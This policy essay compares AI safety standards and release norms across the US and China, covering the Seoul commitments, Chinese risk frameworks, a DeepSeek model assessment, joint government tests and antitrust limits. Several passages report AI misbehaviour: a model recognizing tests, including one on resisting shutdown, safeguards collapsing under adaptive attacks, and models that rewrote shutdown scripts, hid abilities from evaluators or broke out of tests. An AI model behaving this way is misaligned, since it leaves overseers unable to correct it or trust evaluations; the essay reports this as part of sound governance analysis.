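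AI developers have tried something similar on a small scale. In summer 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for misaligned behaviour and published the results. The models were already on sale, so the tests could not affect their release. Firms that compete for the same customers have more to hide from each other than utilities whose power stations are far apart. But Amodei has argued that every laboratory should treat OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in as its own, which resembles the utilities' sense of a shared fate.

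### How to detect decoupling

Common rules can make firms look alike without changing what they do. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organizations adopt formal structures partly to appear legitimate, and then keep them separate from daily work, which is known as decoupling. For example, the American chemical industry adopted a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care after a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical firms. At the time, the code had no outside inspectors and no real penalties.

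Outsiders can look for decoupling at an AI developer by comparing its rules with the tests it runs, the launches it delays and the results it publishes.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-backed institute that tests AI models, expanded its safety benchmark in February 2026 to cover deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. But *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, notes that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these risks. CAICT's published results in 2025 covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models. It may need time to build the new tests. CAICT also publishes results without naming the models, so readers can't tell which developers did badly.

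Delays are harder to interpret. Suppose a rule, properly applied, would delay one launch in ten. A firm that followed it would have a 12% chance of launching 20 models in a row without a delay, since $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$. For 40 launches the chance is about 1.5%, so an outsider who saw no delays would have good reason to suspect that the firm wasn't applying the rule. Even then, the firm's engineers might have fixed each problem before the planned launch date.

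Google and xAI had both signed an international promise to be open about how they managed their models' risks, but each released a model weeks before publishing safety documentation for it. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later, explaining that the release had been experimental. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card about six weeks later.

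### What AI standards fix

| Effort | Vocabulary | Test methods | Thresholds | Release decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Partly | No | Required, but each firm sets its own | Only by the firm's own thresholds |
| Framework 2.0, Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory | Yes | Partly | Yes, as red lines | Only where a developer adopts it |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Yes | General guidance | Principles for grading risk | No |
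| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Joint tests by government institutes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| China–US talks | Not yet | No | No | No |

### The Seoul commitments

The promise that Google and xAI signed dates from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. Its 16 original signatories came from more countries than most lists of frontier developers cover. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere of Canada, Mistral of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu, now Z.AI, of China. Four more companies joined later.

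Each company promised to publish a framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, to define the risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Because each company chose its own thresholds, two signatories could both keep the promise and still make opposite decisions about releasing the same model.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 companies with published policies in December 2025. Ten of them were among the original 16 signatories. Seven of the nine American signatories had published, compared with three of the seven from elsewhere. Nationality may not explain this gap, since most of the firms that had not published were far from the frontier, and Mistral now has to send a framework to European regulators. Publishing a policy also required little. At the deadline xAI had only a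 draft, which applied to future models it was not yet developing.

DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments, but in December 2024 it and 16 other Chinese companies made similar ones through China's AI Industry Alliance, including a promise to test models for dangers before release. By the end of 2024, leading developers in both countries had made similar promises, yet they still went on to release their flagship models through different channels.

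### Chinese standards and DeepSeek

The standard with the most direct effect on a release policy is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, first published in July 2025. It describes "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines", which give early warning that a model is approaching them. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek's December policy refers to red-line categories from version 2.0 of the framework.

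The framework would have made little difference for the model in DeepSeek's most recent outside assessment. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found the model's dangerous abilities below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas it tested. DeepSeek's own policy would therefore put the model in the lowest tier in every area, which requires no red-line analysis. Yet the assessment also found that the model's safety was fragile. Its safety scores fell by about 40 to 65 points out of 100 when testers adapted their attacks to its defences. Outside filters restored 18 to 47 points, but people who download the weights don't have to use the filters.

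Concordia AI also found that the model often recognized common tests, including one on resisting shutdown. The model may therefore resist shutdown more or less often in real use than it did in the test. This is a problem for any shared test, because two developers' models can get the same score but differ in how dangerous they are if one recognizes the test more often than the other.

Concordia AI states that the fee DeepSeek paid for the assessment did not depend on the results and that DeepSeek could not change or veto them. But Concordia AI helped write the red lines that DeepSeek uses, tests DeepSeek's model, and wrote an open-weights framework with Z.AI. INPO also wrote standards and inspected plants against them, but a federal regulator oversaw those plants as well. The DeepSeek model's version number suggests a date of 13 August, about 15 weeks before the assessment appeared, so the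 results probably came too late to influence the model's launch.

The Chinese government's own framework is broader. TC260, the country's main committee for AI safety standards, released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee drafted it with state research bodies and companies under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

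Safety researchers in London or San Francisco would recognize most of the risks described in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The framework divides risks into those inside the technology, those that come from its use, and wider effects on society. It notes that users can strip the safeguards from open models and that no developer can repair every copy. It also criticizes closed models, because outsiders struggle to audit rules that one company has written. The framework mentions models that rewrote shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from evaluators, or broke out of tests into real computer systems.

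TC260's framework grades risk by a system's setting, its intelligence and how widely people use it. OpenAI's thresholds depend only on a model's ability, and DeepSeek's tiers depend on how a model ranks against others. A moderately able model that runs a power grid might therefore get a high risk grade from TC260 and a low one from both companies.

Compliance with the framework is voluntary. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, describes it as a yardstick regulators can use to assess a company. Wen adds that following it may win customers' trust. Carnegie Endowment (2025) also described version 2.0 as non-binding, but thought it might preview technical standards and possibly regulations.

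If technical standards do follow, Concordia AI's red lines could reach them through Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety and chose him to chair it. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that at the group's first meeting Zhou called for countries to consider recognizing each other's test results. But the priorities TC260 published in April were mostly about applications, agents, guardrails and personal data, and did not include a threshold for publishing weights.

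### Certificates and joint tests

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers how an organization manages AI. A company must assign responsibilities, assess risks, keep records and correct its mistakes. It must also justify leaving out any of the 38 controls the standard lists. An outside auditor can then certify the company, and Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. The auditor checks whether a company has a process and follows it, which can reveal some decoupling of policy from practice. But the standard doesn't list abilities too dangerous to release, so a company that publishes every model's weights and one that publishes none could both pass.

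Government institutes have worked on test methods instead. In November 2024 an international network of AI safety institutes began joint testing. Britain, the United States and Singapore ran the same kinds of test on Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in the set-up could change the results. Under a policy with capability thresholds, such differences could determine whether a firm may publish a model. Two developers can only compare thresholds once they have agreed on details such as how many attempts a model gets and which tools it may use.

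The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 shows that agreeing on test methods does not always change a release decision. Four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, the two institutes published findings that the model's safeguards were weak. Moonshot released the weights anyway, and no rule required it to wait. China is not a member of the network, so the evaluators also had no established counterpart in Beijing to share the work with.

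### The China–US talks

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House describing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese government described a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference may be harmless, but most researchers use "superintelligence" for something far beyond current systems, and both governments need to know which incidents the channel covers.

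EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the United States and China to be able to warn each other promptly about serious incidents. As of mid-November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

The agreement did not include slowing development. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) reports that Trump wrote before the talks that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. China's foreign ministry had dismissed American executives' calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". On this point, the two governments had already converged toward less restraint.

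The US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that they agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI but did not go into a definition of superintelligence. It gives no details of the guardrails, so it is weak evidence of a shared threshold. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes unresolved disputes over AI chips and export controls.

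The legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, proposes that the US-China AI talks next address what developers must do before they release a system. That would be the first agenda item to concern release norms directly. An incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, when it is too late to withdraw a model with open weights.

### Antitrust

Companies could try to agree on release dates without waiting for governments, but competitors who agree to hold back products may break antitrust law, even if their intentions are good. An engineers' society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings, but the US Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. Competitors have also cooperated to make products less safe or clean. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete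 on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

The issue reached AI in September 2026, when chatbot subscribers claimed that company leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. If the case rests on public statements alone, it looks weak. American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for regulation, and several executives can hold the same opinion without agreeing to anything. A private promise by the same executives to delay their next models by six weeks would be much harder to defend.

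Developers disagree about how serious an obstacle antitrust law is to cooperation on safety. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), and most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

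The experts' answer works better for some kinds of standards than for others. Developers can probably share test methods and accident reports without much legal risk, as long as they don't discuss prices or launch plans. A common waiting period is safer if a government imposes it, because the companies then don't have to make an agreement with each other. Antitrust law therefore gives firms one more reason to agree on tests but not on release decisions, as the ICH did.

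### Rival institutions and secret tests

Standards can also divide the world into blocs. In July 2026 China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) counts 29 founding members, including Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, and describes them all as Global South countries, though Russia is among them. China hopes to help write international rules through WAICO. The organization's appeal rests partly on models that members can download cheaply, so it has little reason to recommend keeping weights private.

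The United States objects to some of the alternatives too. It called a new United Nations scientific panel on AI "a significant overreach", while China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. A country could choose a set of safety rules because of its alliances, with little thought about the models.

Technical work has been less divided than diplomacy. TC260 calls for countries to coordinate their technical standards, even though it gives WAICO a leading role. The EU's AI Office invited Concordia AI and 19 other organizations to a 2026 workshop on the qualifications outside evaluators should have. The ICH also began with three rich regions, and China's drug regulator did not join until 2017. Separate institutions can adopt the same tests later, and this will be easier if their tests are compatible from the start.

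Secrecy is a harder problem. Evaluators need to use the same questions to get comparable scores, but a good question about making a virus or attacking a power station may itself help an attacker. Models can also learn the answers if the questions appear online. Governments may be especially unwilling to show a rival which hacking skills they test for, since the choice could reveal weaknesses in their own networks.

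Nuclear operators found a partial solution by sharing reports with each other but not with the public. AI institutes could agree on a test format, exchange harmless sample questions to check that their scores match, and keep the dangerous ones secret. Each institute would have to trust that the others' secret questions were as hard as its own. Decoupling would also be harder to detect, because the public would have to trust all the institutes.

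### Should every country use the same threshold?

Countries have some good reasons to keep their own thresholds. A country whose hospitals run old software may be more exposed to hacking than one that repairs flaws quickly. People may disagree about how much risk is worth taking for faster research or cheaper services, and better tests won't settle that. Separate decisions also protect against shared mistakes. A joint decision on thalidomide, for example, could have exposed Americans to the drug as well as Britons and West Germans.

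That argument works well for hosted models, because a country can block a service or demand stricter filters, but poorly for open weights. Thalidomide sold in Germany mostly stayed in Germany, whereas a model published in one country is available in every country within hours. If governments set different thresholds for open weights, the loosest one largely determines what people everywhere can download.

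Some Chinese scholars already treat distribution as a separate source of danger. *AI Safety in China #26* describes a proposal by Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University to sort open models into three levels by their capability and how far they could spread. A capable model with restricted distribution could stay in a low level, while a model that would be a serious threat if malicious people used it would be in the highest. Liao and Zhang do not think open models urgently need regulation yet, but they warn that a jump in capability could change this quickly.

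A similar division could work internationally, with governments keeping their own thresholds for hosted services and negotiating a common one for publishing weights. The negotiation would be difficult because a strict limit on open weights would hurt Chinese firms more than American ones. American firms already keep their flagship models closed, while open weights are Chinese firms' main way of reaching foreign customers. Beijing could reasonably ask for something in return, such as better access to chips, which Washington restricted further just before the Shenzhen summit, according to BigGo Finance.
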